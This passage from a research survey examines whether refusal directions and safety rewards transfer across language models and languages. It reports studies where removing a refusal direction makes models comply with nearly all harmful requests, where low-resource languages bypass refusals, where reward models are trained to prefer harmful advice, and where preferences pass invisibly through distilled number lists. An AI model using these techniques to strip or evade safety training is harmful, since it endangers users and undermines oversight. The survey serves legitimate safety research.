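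Suppose a small model's best match is 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20, and a larger model's is 0.35 with a threshold of 0.28. Calibration turns these into 0.125 and 0.097, so the larger model now looks less aligned. Shi and colleagues found this kind of change in three of four model families. The table gives the average rank correlation between a language model's size and its CKA with vision models:

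| Language model family | Best match, uncalibrated | Best match, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign in all four families when the comparison instead used fixed layers, from either the middle or the end of the network. The disappearance of the global trend is therefore weak evidence that networks don't converge globally.

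These results are also not good evidence that separately trained networks come to represent things alike. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA trends rest on three model sizes each. Calibrating every pair of layers before picking the best one reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, which Shi and colleagues had not predicted. When they stopped clipping extreme activations, the mid-depth BLOOMZ trend became −1.00 for CKA and −0.92 for nearest neighbours, so even the trend that survived the Aristotelian correction depends on how researchers prepare the activations.

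### Two language models are closer than text and images

All of these trends concern whether agreement between language models and vision models grows with size. But someone who wants to move a safety score between two existing language models needs to know how much those two models agree now.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the set from which each item's nearest neighbours are drawn from 1,024 items to 15 million. The share of the ten nearest neighbours that a language model and a vision model had in common fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With few items, two networks can share neighbours simply because nothing closer is available. Pairs of the same kind, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets. Shi and colleagues reply that ten neighbours among millions is a much finer test than ten among a thousand. This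 explains at least part of the drop, but it doesn't affect the contrast with same-kind pairs.

Koepke and colleagues also gave six language models detailed descriptions of photographs and compared the distances between descriptions of the same kind of object. The rank correlations were 0.94 to 0.98, even across model families. A safety reward has to order responses to one prompt, which are often on the same subject. Of these measurements, this one is therefore probably the closest to what the reward requires, although descriptions of photographs rarely differ in how dangerous they are.

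Two networks can also come to represent things alike from different starting weights. Shi and colleagues compared copies of Pythia-410M trained from different random seeds and found that their neighbour overlap hardly changed as the test set grew from the captions of 256 images to those of 16,384. These copies shared an architecture and training data, so they are an easier case than models from two developers.

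### Whether one direction carries over

Two networks can be very similar overall and still not match at all in the one direction that a safety score uses. According to *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024), measures like CKA reflect how well the best linear scores for two networks agree on average over many tasks. CKA also gives more weight to directions in which activations vary more, as *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) explains. If two networks match perfectly in a direction that holds 99% of their variation and have nothing in common in the remaining 1%, their CKA is 0.9999. But if the safety information lies in that 1%, the safety score can't be translated from one network to the other.

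Two networks' representations can have low similarity even when one can be translated perfectly into the other. If a network computes its output as W h, then replacing the activations h by V h and the weights W by W V⁻¹ gives the same output for any invertible matrix V. Shi and colleagues trained linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their input and reconstruct it. With unlimited data and plain gradient descent, none of 500 pairs of runs came within 0.01 of a perfect CKA similarity score. The best solutions to this task differ only by an invertible linear map, so a linear score fitted on one run would carry over exactly to another through that map. Adding weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, removed the disagreement between runs.

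The direct test is to fit a map between two models and move a direction through it. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved probes from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M on eight classification tasks. It also moved steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its activations, from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to the 9-billion-parameter version, where they changed the language of the response. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) moved steering vectors from small Llama 3 models to the 8B version, and in most cases they had effects similar to the originals. So a direction can still work after a linear map carries it to a model of a different size. But these transfers were all between models of the same family, as were the log-ratio transfers of Mitchell and colleagues.

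A probe and a steering vector also need different maps, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) sets out. A steering vector is a change in activations, so it goes through the map from A to B. A probe's weights go through the transpose of the map from B to A, as in the formula at the start of this section. Suppose B has the same two activations as A, except that the second is ten times larger. The steering vector (1, 1) becomes (1, 10), while the probe (1, 1) becomes (1, 0.1), nearly 80 degrees away. The two rules give the same direction only if the map is a rotation, possibly with uniform scaling. An extracted reward is a probe, so a researcher who moved it as if it were a steering vector could wrongly conclude that it was specific to its source model.

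The map also depends on the text used to fit it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* uses neutral text without concept labels, so that the concept being tested doesn't shape the map. But if that text contains few harmful answers, the map may be least accurate on harmful answers, which a safety score has to detect.

### Shared structure that a model may not use

Even if a safety direction carries over and sorts responses correctly in the second network, that network may not use the direction in determining whether to refuse. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) stresses that CKA and related measures compare what a linear readout can recover from two systems, and that their inventors never meant them to show that the systems work the same way internally.

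Similarity between networks also doesn't establish what their shared structure represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises this as the disjunction problem, an old puzzle in the philosophy of mind. If an internal state correlates with two things that usually occur together, the correlations can't establish which of them it represents. The probes of Wang and colleagues had this fault, since they responded to instruction patterns that accompanied harmful requests. Two networks could both encode those patterns and agree closely on every measure of similarity, yet share nothing specific to harm. *The Concept of Representation in ML* recommends looking at what a representation does in a task.

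Steering can test whether a model's behaviour depends on a direction in its representations, which a high similarity score can't show. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fits a rotation between two models on one set of concepts, then uses it to steer the second model towards concepts left out of the fitting. If a transferred safety direction changed how often the second model refused, while random directions of the same size did not, that would be evidence that the model's behaviour depends on the safety direction.

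## Whether safety concepts match across models and languages

Researchers have mostly run steering tests of this kind on refusals, which are easy to count. In many open models, a single direction in the activations strongly affects whether the model refuses. If these directions matched across models from different developers, a reward extracted from one model would be more likely to work on another. But a refusal direction combines several things, and a match could come from any of them.

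### What a refusal direction contains

A refusal direction is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless prompts. Write h(x) for the activations at the end of prompt x, before the model has written anything. Then

r = (average of h(x) over harmful prompts) − (average of h(x) over harmless prompts).

Each combination of layer and token position near the end of the prompt gives a different r. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) choose among these candidates using an earlier method from Arditi and colleagues. They remove each candidate from the model's activations and keep the one whose removal most lowers a refusal score, which is the log-odds that the response opens with a typical refusal word such as "Sorry".

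Removing a direction r means replacing each activation h with h − (u · h)u at every layer, where u is r scaled to length one. This leaves the activations with no component along u. Researchers strengthen refusal by adding a multiple of u to the activations at a single layer.

The harmfulness of the prompts, the model's readiness to refuse and the wording of its refusals all influence which direction comes out. They are different things, and each calls for its own evidence of a match:

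| What could match | Evidence of a match |
|---|---|
| Recognising that a request is harmful | Activations separate harmful from harmless prompts in the same way |
| Deciding to refuse | Adding or removing the same direction changes the refusal rate |
| Wording the refusal | Refusals use similar phrases and give similar reasons |

In a model that refuses every harmful prompt and no harmless one, recognising harm and deciding to refuse always occur together, so r can't separate the two. Wang and colleagues treat refusal as a later step that depends on recognising harm, and they cite evidence that models encode harmfulness and refusal differently.

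Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, encountered this difference in the Dolphin models, which their developer had fine-tuned to ignore safety rules. In the 3-billion-parameter Dolphin model built on Qwen2.5, activations for harmful and harmless prompts largely overlapped, but they separated when a system prompt told the model to refuse harmful requests. Strengthening the direction extracted with this system prompt raised the model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 50.0% to 86.0%, even without the prompt. Strengthening the direction extracted without the prompt lowered the rate to 33.6%.

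The model presumably knew as much about poisons in both cases, so r seems to follow whether the model decides to refuse more than whether it recognizes harm. But the system prompt lists kinds of harmful request, so it may also have helped the model recognize harm.

A refusal direction, like the clusters that Haldar and colleagues measured, comes from comparing prompts, so it doesn't show how a model ranks two answers to the same prompt.

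### Copying a direction between two Qwen models

Abu Shairah and colleagues also tested whether one model's direction works in another. Their method, Rank-One Safety Injection, changes a model's weights permanently. It applies to every matrix W that writes to the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to. The new matrix is

W + α u w̄ᵀ,

where w̄ is the average of the rows of W and α sets the strength. For an input z, the matrix now outputs its usual W z plus α(w̄ · z)u. Each layer therefore adds a push along u, and the size of the push is α times the average entry of the usual output.

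A direction can only be copied directly if both models have the same number of activations per layer. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct do, so Abu Shairah and colleagues swapped directions between them. The table gives the share of harmful or adversarial prompts that succeeded, in per cent:

| Benchmark | 14B, original | 14B, own direction | 14B, direction from 32B | 32B, original | 32B, own direction | 32B, direction from 14B |
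|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | 32.3 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 42.0 | 21.7 | 28.7 |
| HarmBench | 7.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 18.4 | 12.2 | 12.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 12.1 | 5.1 | 4.3 | 14.8 | 10.4 | 11.9 |
| WildJailbreak | 81.2 | 43.9 | 34.5 | 83.3 | 72.6 | 76.9 |

The copied directions helped on every benchmark, and the 14B model did at least as well with the 32B model's direction as with its own. Scores on tests of general ability barely changed, so the models didn't become safer by becoming less capable.

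This is weaker evidence for a shared safety concept than it looks, because the two models come from the same developer and generation, and their pretraining text and safety data were probably much the same.

The transfer works without a map between the models' coordinates, which is also puzzling. If two networks had learned their coordinates independently, a vector copied unchanged from one to the other should do about as well as a random vector. Either the Qwen models share coordinates for some reason, or the method doesn't need a very accurate direction. Abu Shairah and colleagues don't report a run with a random direction, which would distinguish between these explanations.

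Another of their results makes such a run more desirable. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a direction extracted from a single pair of prompts raised the refusal rate from 89.8% to 99.1%, about as much as one extracted from 100 pairs. They take this to mean that the safety direction is dominant in the activations. It could also mean that many directions would work as well. But a poorly chosen direction lowered refusal in three of the four Dolphin models, so injecting just any direction doesn't make every model refuse more.

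### A map fitted on harmless text

Models of different families need a map between their activations. As the previous section discussed, a map fitted on harmless text might be least accurate on harmful text. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* by moving a direction from language models into image generators.

They started with 1,000 pairs of image prompts. Each pair has a safe and an unsafe version of nearly the same scene, such as a man lying still on a pavement at night and a bloodied corpse lying there. For each pair, they averaged a language model's final-layer activations over the tokens of each prompt and subtracted the unsafe average from the safe one. The mean of these differences is the safety direction, v, which points towards safety, unlike r.

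Next, they ran 27,000 harmless texts through both the language model and the text encoder of an image generator, the network that turns the user's prompt into activations for drawing the image. After subtracting each network's average, they fitted a map T so that

T h_source(a) ≈ h_target(a)

for each harmless text a. The direction for the target is T v, rescaled to suit the typical size of the target's activations. During generation, they added a multiple of it to the activations of every token in the prompt. No unsafe text went through the target before the test.

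They tried a pure rotation, a general linear map and a small neural network as T. The table gives the percentage of images that either of two detectors flagged as unsafe, on 4,703 prompts from a public benchmark:

| Direction added | Flux1-Schnell | Flux1-Dev | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 28.6 | 38.4 | 30.4 |
| Random | 28.1 | 29.9 | 22.2 | 17.1 |
| Extracted from the target itself | 8.5 | 9.6 | 16.3 | 9.1 |
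| From Llama, linear map | 11.0 | 12.4 | 17.1 | 10.5 |
| From Mistral, linear map | 10.6 | 11.8 | 17.4 | 10.8 |
| From Llama, rotation | 3.8 | 3.5 | 8.7 | 0.2 |

The clearest result comes from the two Flux models, where Poppi and colleagues steered the T5-XXL encoder. Directions from Llama and Mistral removed well over half of the unsafe images, while a random direction had almost no effect. T5-XXL has a different architecture from Llama and Mistral and comes from a different developer. Of the transfers between models discussed here, this one has the least similar source and target.

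The results on the other two generators are harder to interpret. A random direction achieved about three quarters of the drop that Llama's direction did through the linear map on Qwen-Image, and about two thirds on Z-Image-Turbo. Some of the apparent safety probably comes from garbling the prompt, since an image unrelated to its prompt can't show the harm described in it. The rotation's 0.2% on Z-Image-Turbo has the same problem, because the images matched their captions much less closely.

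A simpler baseline also did fairly well on Flux1-Schnell. Poppi and colleagues used only the target's encoder to turn the names of the harm categories into a direction, which cut the share of unsafe images to 14.9%. So part of the effect can be achieved without a second model, though the images matched their captions less well than with the transferred directions.

A text encoder neither decides to refuse nor produces refusal wording, so the transferred direction can only distinguish kinds of content, such as a corpse from a sleeping man. This supports the view that the models share a recognition of harm, at least for violent and sexual scenes. A map fitted on harmless captions and encyclopedia text was accurate enough to transfer the direction, although Wikipedia articles also describe wars and murders, so the fitting data probably included related words.

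For an extracted reward, this makes it more plausible that a reader from one model family could replace a reader from another, but it doesn't show whether two developers' safety training rewards the same answers.

### Refusal in fourteen languages

The strongest claims that safety concepts are universal are about different languages within a single model. Wang and colleagues translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages and extracted refusal directions from models in the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama-3 and Gemma-2 families.

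Removing the English direction made every tested model comply with far more harmful requests in the other languages too. In three models, removing a direction extracted from German, Chinese or Thai prompts raised compliance to around 90% or more in nearly every language. The directions for different languages were close to parallel.

Yet the same models were not equally safe in every language. Before any intervention, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute this to harmful and harmless prompts being weakly separated outside English. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares each prompt's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. The score is near 1 when the groups are clearly separated and near 0 when they overlap. For this Llama model, it was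 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German.

So a model's decision to refuse can match across languages even when its recognition of harm doesn't. A reward fitted to English prompts could have the right direction for German but still misclassify individual requests, because harmful and harmless requests lie closer together in German than in English.

### Languages with little safety training

All the non-English directions in that main test came from languages in which the models already refused fairly reliably. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the procedure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model complied with after losing each direction:

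| Direction removed | English requests | Belarusian requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% |
| English | almost 100% | 99% |
| Belarusian | 93% | at least 90% |
| Bashkir | 6% | 44% |
| Tajik | 33% | 72% |

The Belarusian direction worked almost as well as the English one, while the Bashkir direction had almost no effect in English. The model already complied with 87.9% of harmful Bashkir requests and 92.0% of harmful Tajik ones. If a model rarely refuses in a language, its average activations on harmful prompts contain little information about refusal, and r mostly reflects the topics of the prompts.

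To compare languages with such different starting points, Ivanova uses

(compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before),

the share of the remaining refusals that removing a direction eliminates. Removing the Bashkir direction on Bashkir requests gives −1.30, so the model refused more often afterwards.

Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions have no reliable effect on any language. That is a little too strong for Tajik. The Tajik direction's effect on Belarusian requests is (0.72 − 0.247) / 0.753, or about 0.63, which is within the range Ivanova reports for most of the successful transfers. Transfer seems to be weaker from less aligned source languages, with exceptions.

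The refusal directions for Bashkir and Tajik pointed well away from the English one, but adding the English direction still cut compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. These drops don't show that the model recognises harm in those languages, because adding a strong refusal direction can also make a model refuse harmless requests.

An experiment by Abu Shairah and colleagues fits the same pattern. Yi-6B-Chat refused only 34.6% of harmful requests in Arabic. Injecting a direction extracted from Arabic prompts raised the refusal rate to 50.9%, while a direction extracted from prompts in English, the language in which the model is better aligned, raised it to 77.8%.

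### Near-zero similarity in four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, compared directions without changing the models' behaviour. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful prompts and also rewrote them to suit local culture. The table gives the cosine similarity between the English direction and the direction from the literal translations at layer 16, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation:

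| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.07 | −0.15 | −0.04 |
| Hausa | −0.02 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Swahili | −0.15 | 0.46 | −0.02 |
| Twi | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

Apart from Swahili in Llama, the similarities scatter around zero and average 0.00. The directions from the culturally adapted prompts gave almost the same results and were nearly parallel to those from the literal translations (0.95 to 0.996), partly because both directions subtract the same average over harmless prompts.

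Oppong and colleagues read these results as strong evidence against a universal representation of harm in the languages they studied. But the comparison may understate the match because it uses the same layer in every model. Wang and colleagues chose the layer separately for each direction and found the closest match in Llama around layer 12. Ivanova's results also show that a direction can influence refusal in a language whose own direction is different.

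Even so, these numbers are hard to reconcile with a refusal direction that works the same way in every language. It is more defensible to say that a model's refusal directions match across the languages in which it refuses reliably, and match less well in other languages. Languages with little safety training also tend to have little pretraining text, so the model's weak grasp of them could explain some of the mismatch.

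*Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about where the languages do overlap. It looked for connections between neurons in neighbouring layers that matter for refusing harmful requests but not for ordinary answers. English shared a small set of these with each of the other languages. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the shared set raised the success rate of harmful requests from 32.5% to 91.7% on one benchmark, while disabling a random set of the same size gave a rate of 32.3%. In Llama-3.1-8B, disabling the shared set raised the rate from 31.4% to 52.7%.

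In Qwen3-8B, disabling all the safety connections of each language raised the rate to 82.7%, but disabling only the shared connections did more damage. One would expect disabling the larger set to do at least as much damage, so it's unclear how far the shared set works as the separate "bridge" that Miao and colleagues describe.

Each of these comparisons is within a single network, where every language passes through the same weights and the same later layers produce any refusal. A match between English and German in Llama therefore does not show that Llama and Gemma match. Wang and colleagues found matches across languages in several model families, but they didn't compare one family's direction with another's.

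### One decision, several kinds of refusal

Even in English, refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) extracted directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance. Some concerned harm, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others concerned requests that were incomplete, beyond the model's abilities, or addressed to it as if it were human.

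In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were nearly perpendicular. Safety-related refusals were generally more similar to one another than to refusals of incomplete or impossible requests.

A cosine similarity of 0.5 between two directions may not mean that their categories share anything, because ten of the 11 directions start from the same pool of harmless prompts. Suppose two categories have nothing in common, and their average activations are as far from each other as each is from the harmless average. The three averages then form an equilateral triangle, so the angle between the two directions is 60 degrees, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.5. Pairs with similarities well above 0.5 are therefore better evidence of something shared than pairs near it.

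The steering results are more informative. Adding any of the directions made the model refuse harmful and harmless prompts more often, and the two rates rose together in much the same way each time. But the wording of the refusals varied with the direction, as the model cited a policy, asked for missing information or deflected the request. Joad and colleagues also found a core of internal features common to many kinds of refusal, along with others specific to one kind.

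So there may be one decision to refuse, which many different reasons can trigger. This conclusion needs some caution, because the model refused nearly everything at the strengths that Joad and colleagues report, and directions can't differ much in their effect on the refusal rate once it approaches 100%.

Removing directions revealed a larger difference. When the safety direction was removed, refusals of harmful requests collapsed, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the incomplete, impossible or misdirected requests. Removing a direction built from all 11 categories suppressed refusals broadly.

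An extracted reward that captures a shared decision to refuse might transfer easily, because many models have something like it. But the reward would also give a high score to refusing a harmless request, such as one for a pasta recipe, so it would measure refusal across models rather than safety.

### Reward models trained to prefer harmful advice

One way to test whether a reward treats different harms as one thing is to change its preference about one harm and see whether its preferences about the others also change. Training a language model on harmful examples from one domain can make it behave badly in unrelated ones, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) looked for the same effect in explicit reward models.

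They used two reward models from the Skywork series, one built on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Qwen3-8B. They trained each on 1,000 pairs of answers to medical or financial questions, with the harmful answer marked as the better one. Then they tested each model on 799 pairs covering eight kinds of advice, including legal advice, relationships and home repairs. A different language model wrote the test pairs, so that the reward models couldn't rely on one writer's style.

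The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which each model preferred the harmful answer. The last two rows are the language models behind the reward models, trained on the same pairs with DPO:

| Model | Before | After medical pairs | After financial pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model on Llama | 0 | 87.6 | 95.5 or 97.6 |
| Reward model on Qwen | 0 | 91.5 | 95.7 |
| Llama language model | 24.8 | 66.8 | 71.2 |
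| Qwen language model | 22.5 | 30.0 | 30.9 |

Puri and Prakash give both figures for the Llama reward model trained on financial pairs. As a control, they trained it on medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the more polite one was marked as better. The control model preferred the harmful answer in only 9.5% of test pairs.

So the reward models had learned something that medical, legal and household advice have in common. But the effect varied by topic. After medical training, the Llama reward model scored the harmful answer higher in every pair about home safety but in only 55% of pairs about relationships.

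The reversal also did not extend to all kinds of harm. The same Llama reward models still scored 85.3% (medical) and 89.8% (financial) on the safety part of RewardBench 2, down from 96.3%. If a single preference against harm determined the scores on both tests, reversing it should have sharply lowered both. Plausible-sounding bad advice seems partly separate from the kinds of harm in the benchmark.

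#### What changed inside the reward models

An explicit reward is the dot product w · h, where w is the reward model's weights and h is the activations at the response's last token. In the Llama reward model, the activations for the sound and harmful answers to a question were 27.6 degrees apart before training. The angle fell to about 3.5 degrees after harmful training and about 4 degrees after politeness training, so the narrowing was not specific to harmful training. But in the harmful runs, the activations for harmful answers also turned closer to w than those for sound answers, which gave the harmful answers the higher score.

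The politeness run is a reason to worry about fitting a reward to a narrow data set. Before the run, sound answers scored an average of 37 points higher than harmful ones. Afterwards the gap was 3 points, although no training pair contained a harmful answer.

#### Comparing the reward models with the language models

Puri and Prakash conclude that reward models are more vulnerable to this kind of reversal than language models. But their comparison uses each answer's probability per token under the trained language model, without dividing by the probability under the base model. This mixes the base model's tendencies with the effect of training, as with the lax and cautious models at the beginning. The implicit reward in the Qwen language model might therefore have reversed much more than the change from 22.5% to 30.9% indicates.

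The Llama and Qwen reward models responded alike, even though Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit preferences from their base models, so perhaps the base matters less for harmful advice. But the two models belong to one series, presumably share much of their original preference data, and were given the same 1,000 pairs in the experiment. Puri and Prakash also did not test whether a direction from one model works in the other, so the two families could behave the same way while using different internal representations.

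### Misaligned models from one starting point

Puri and Prakash describe work by Soligo and colleagues, who found similar misalignment directions in models fine-tuned separately on different narrow data sets. Adding such a direction brought out misaligned behaviour, and removing it suppressed the behaviour. Arturi and colleagues found a similar overlap in the weights, where the changes made by different harmful tasks lay in nearby subspaces, at angles of around 20 degrees.

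*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that the directional evidence for convergence has little independence. All the fine-tuned models in it started from the same released checkpoint and differ in their data sets, so the convergence is between updates to one starting point. If that checkpoint already had a direction for harmful behaviour, every fine-tune could have strengthened it.

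*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) traced each fine-tuned model's misalignment direction back to individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The models had three head locations in common. When the text of the response was held fixed, activations at those locations in one model could only partly replace those in another, even between models that shared a starting point.

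Rewards extracted from two models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint could agree because of the shared initialisation. Their agreement would be weak evidence about a model with a different initialisation.

### Why models might agree

Models with separate weights can still agree for reasons other than having independently learned what is safe.

Where safety concepts match across models, shared pretraining text is probably the most important reason. Developers train on largely the same web pages, which describe corpses and weapons in similar terms. A network can learn to tell violent scenes from peaceful ones from this text without any safety training. This would explain why Poppi and colleagues could transfer a safety direction into a text encoder, but it would not explain agreement between models about when to refuse.

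Models could agree about refusals because many developers use the same publicly available safety data, most of which is in English. This would fit the results across languages, where refusal matches best in languages that safety training seems to have reached. To test this explanation between models, researchers would need models from two developers with separate safety data, and none of the comparisons above established that the data was separate.

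Models may also match because a developer trained one on answers that another wrote. The new model can pick up the other's refusal phrases, and perhaps less visible traits too, so similar refusal wording is the least convincing kind of match.

If rewards from two models agree because the models trained on similar web text, that is enough for someone who only wants to move a reward from Llama to Mistral, since future models will probably train on similar text too. But this agreement doesn't show that the rewards capture what makes answers safe, because models that learned from the same text can also share its mistakes. If that text rarely describes a certain kind of fraud as harmful, rewards from both models might rate helpful instructions for it as safe, and comparing the rewards would not reveal the error.

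## What passes from one model to another through its outputs

Developers often use distillation, which means training one model (the student) on answers written by another (the teacher). Several studies have found that a student can pick up refusal phrases and also preferences that the answers never mention.

Beigi, Bou and their colleagues fitted their extracted rewards to sampled responses. Their methods give a high score to whatever makes a response more typical of the aligned model than of the base model. If the responses contain statistical traces of the source model unrelated to safety, the reward could learn those traces too, and nobody reading the responses would notice.

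### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría set out to reproduce it with open models in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026). They gave a teacher a system prompt saying, for example, that it loves pandas and thinks about them all the time. The teacher then continued 30,000 short lists of numbers between 0 and 999. A filter rejected anything that wasn't a well-formed list, and 10,000 of the remaining lists became training data.

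The student was a fresh copy of the same model, without the system prompt. After training on the lists, it answered questions about its favourite animal. A control student trained on lists the model had written without a system prompt.

Qwen2.5-7B named several of the animals much more often after training on the matching lists. The effect was larger for politicians. When the teacher's system prompt favoured Donald Trump, the student named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control.

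The effect is real but uneven. After training on the lists for elephants, dogs and tigers, Qwen named those animals less often than the control did. Gemma showed a weaker effect than Qwen, and Ministral-8B showed almost none. Training on the animal lists also reduced the share of Qwen's replies that were valid answers from about 99% to about half.

The trace is very faint in any one list. A simple classifier for telling panda lists from control lists had an AUC of 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. But a difference this small can become obvious when averaged over a whole data set. If 0.53 reflects a real difference and the classifier's scores are roughly normal, the mean scores of the two kinds of list differ by about 0.11 standard deviations. Averaging over 10,000 lists makes the standard deviation a hundred times smaller, so the same difference becomes about 11 standard deviations. A reward fitted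 to thousands of responses could benefit from the same averaging.

Training data can also carry a trace of the teacher that students don't pick up. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) approximately recovered the teacher's system prompt from training data, even when that data barely changed the behaviour of Llama-3 students. This recovery is probably more relevant to fitting a reward than the students' behaviour is, because the reward is fitted to the data.

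*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. It also reports that the effect weakens or disappears if the student's system prompt changes between training and testing. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) obtained the effect by training all the weights of a small model, so LoRA isn't necessary.

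### Why shared weights help

Cloud and colleagues explain the effect with an argument about a single training step. The argument assumes that both models share an initialisation.

Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights, and a small change d to the weights gives the teacher its preference. Let J be a table of how much each output on some unrelated prompts changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs on those prompts then differ from the student's by J d. If the student takes one training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

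s = η Jᵀ J d,

where η is a small positive step size. The dot product of this step with the teacher's change is

d · s = η (J d) · (J d).

The dot product of a list of numbers with itself is never negative, so the student either moves towards the teacher's change d or, if the preference has no effect on these outputs, doesn't move. If d was a small step that reduced the error on the preference, the student's change s reduces that error too. This holds even if the prompts are unrelated to the preference.

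Now suppose the weights differ. Write J₁ and d₁ for the teacher, J₂ for the student, and d₂ for the change that would give the student the same preference. The preference contributes η J₂ᵀ J₁ d₁ to the student's step, and the dot product with d₂ becomes

η (J₂ d₂) · (J₁ d₁).

This can have either sign. It is positive if the preference shifts the unrelated outputs in similar ways in both models. Suppose the preference shifts three of the teacher's outputs by 2, −1 and 1. Ignoring η, the dot product is 6 for a student with the same weights as the teacher. It is 3 for a student whose outputs the same preference would shift by 1, −1 and 0. It is zero if the shifts would be 1, 2 and 0, and then none of the preference passes to the student.

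Shared initialisation guarantees that the first small step doesn't go the wrong way, but this doesn't rule out a preference passing between models with different weights. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) notes that later work replaced shared initialisation with a weaker condition, compatibility between the two models' output layers.

### Whether shared weights are necessary

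Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue that the traces a model leaves in its outputs come mostly from accidental connections in its weights, which only a model with the same accidental connections could pick up. A meaningful trace would instead come from something the model had learned about the world. For example, a model that loves cats might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives.

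To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken meaningful connections and add accidental ones. Adding it made the student's shift in preference 1.9 times as large in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Llama 3.1 8B.

I think this is fairly good evidence that accidental connections can carry a preference, but as Hadley and Gultepe acknowledge, it isn't evidence that nothing else can. Their teacher and student always came from the same model, so they didn't test whether shared initialisation is necessary.

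Another of their experiments suggests that the lists contained information about how the researchers had produced the teacher's preference, as well as about the preference itself. When they produced it by adding a steering vector at one layer, training changed the student's activations along nearly the same vector, most strongly at that layer. When they used a system prompt instead, the student showed no such match.

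The traces do seem to carry some meaning, though. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training on one teacher's data changed a student's probability of naming each of 30 colours, cities or animals. A teacher that preferred "emerald" raised the probability of "green" by a larger factor than that of "emerald". After adjusting for answers that rose whatever the teacher preferred, they found that related answers gained more than unrelated ones in all 30 experimental conditions, a pattern that purely accidental connections shouldn't produce.

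In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own preference. The teacher's preference still gained the most in about 25% of cases, compared with about 3% under random ordering. Zhao and Zhong also used only teachers and students that started from the same model.

#### Changing what the two models share

Tang and colleagues tested the requirement directly by varying what the teacher and student had in common. They used small Pythia and OLMo models that had only been pretrained. They fine-tuned each teacher to prefer an animal, then trained students on lists of numbers the teacher generated. The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did. The gains are in percentage points, and the median covers only the students counted in the column before it.

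| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different pretraining text | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
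| OLMo, different starting weights, same pretraining text | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Every row contains far more of these students than chance would explain. In Pythia, with different starting weights and a different data order, there were 5,010, whereas randomly relabelling the students produced more than 586 only 5% of the time. Shared initialisation is therefore not necessary.

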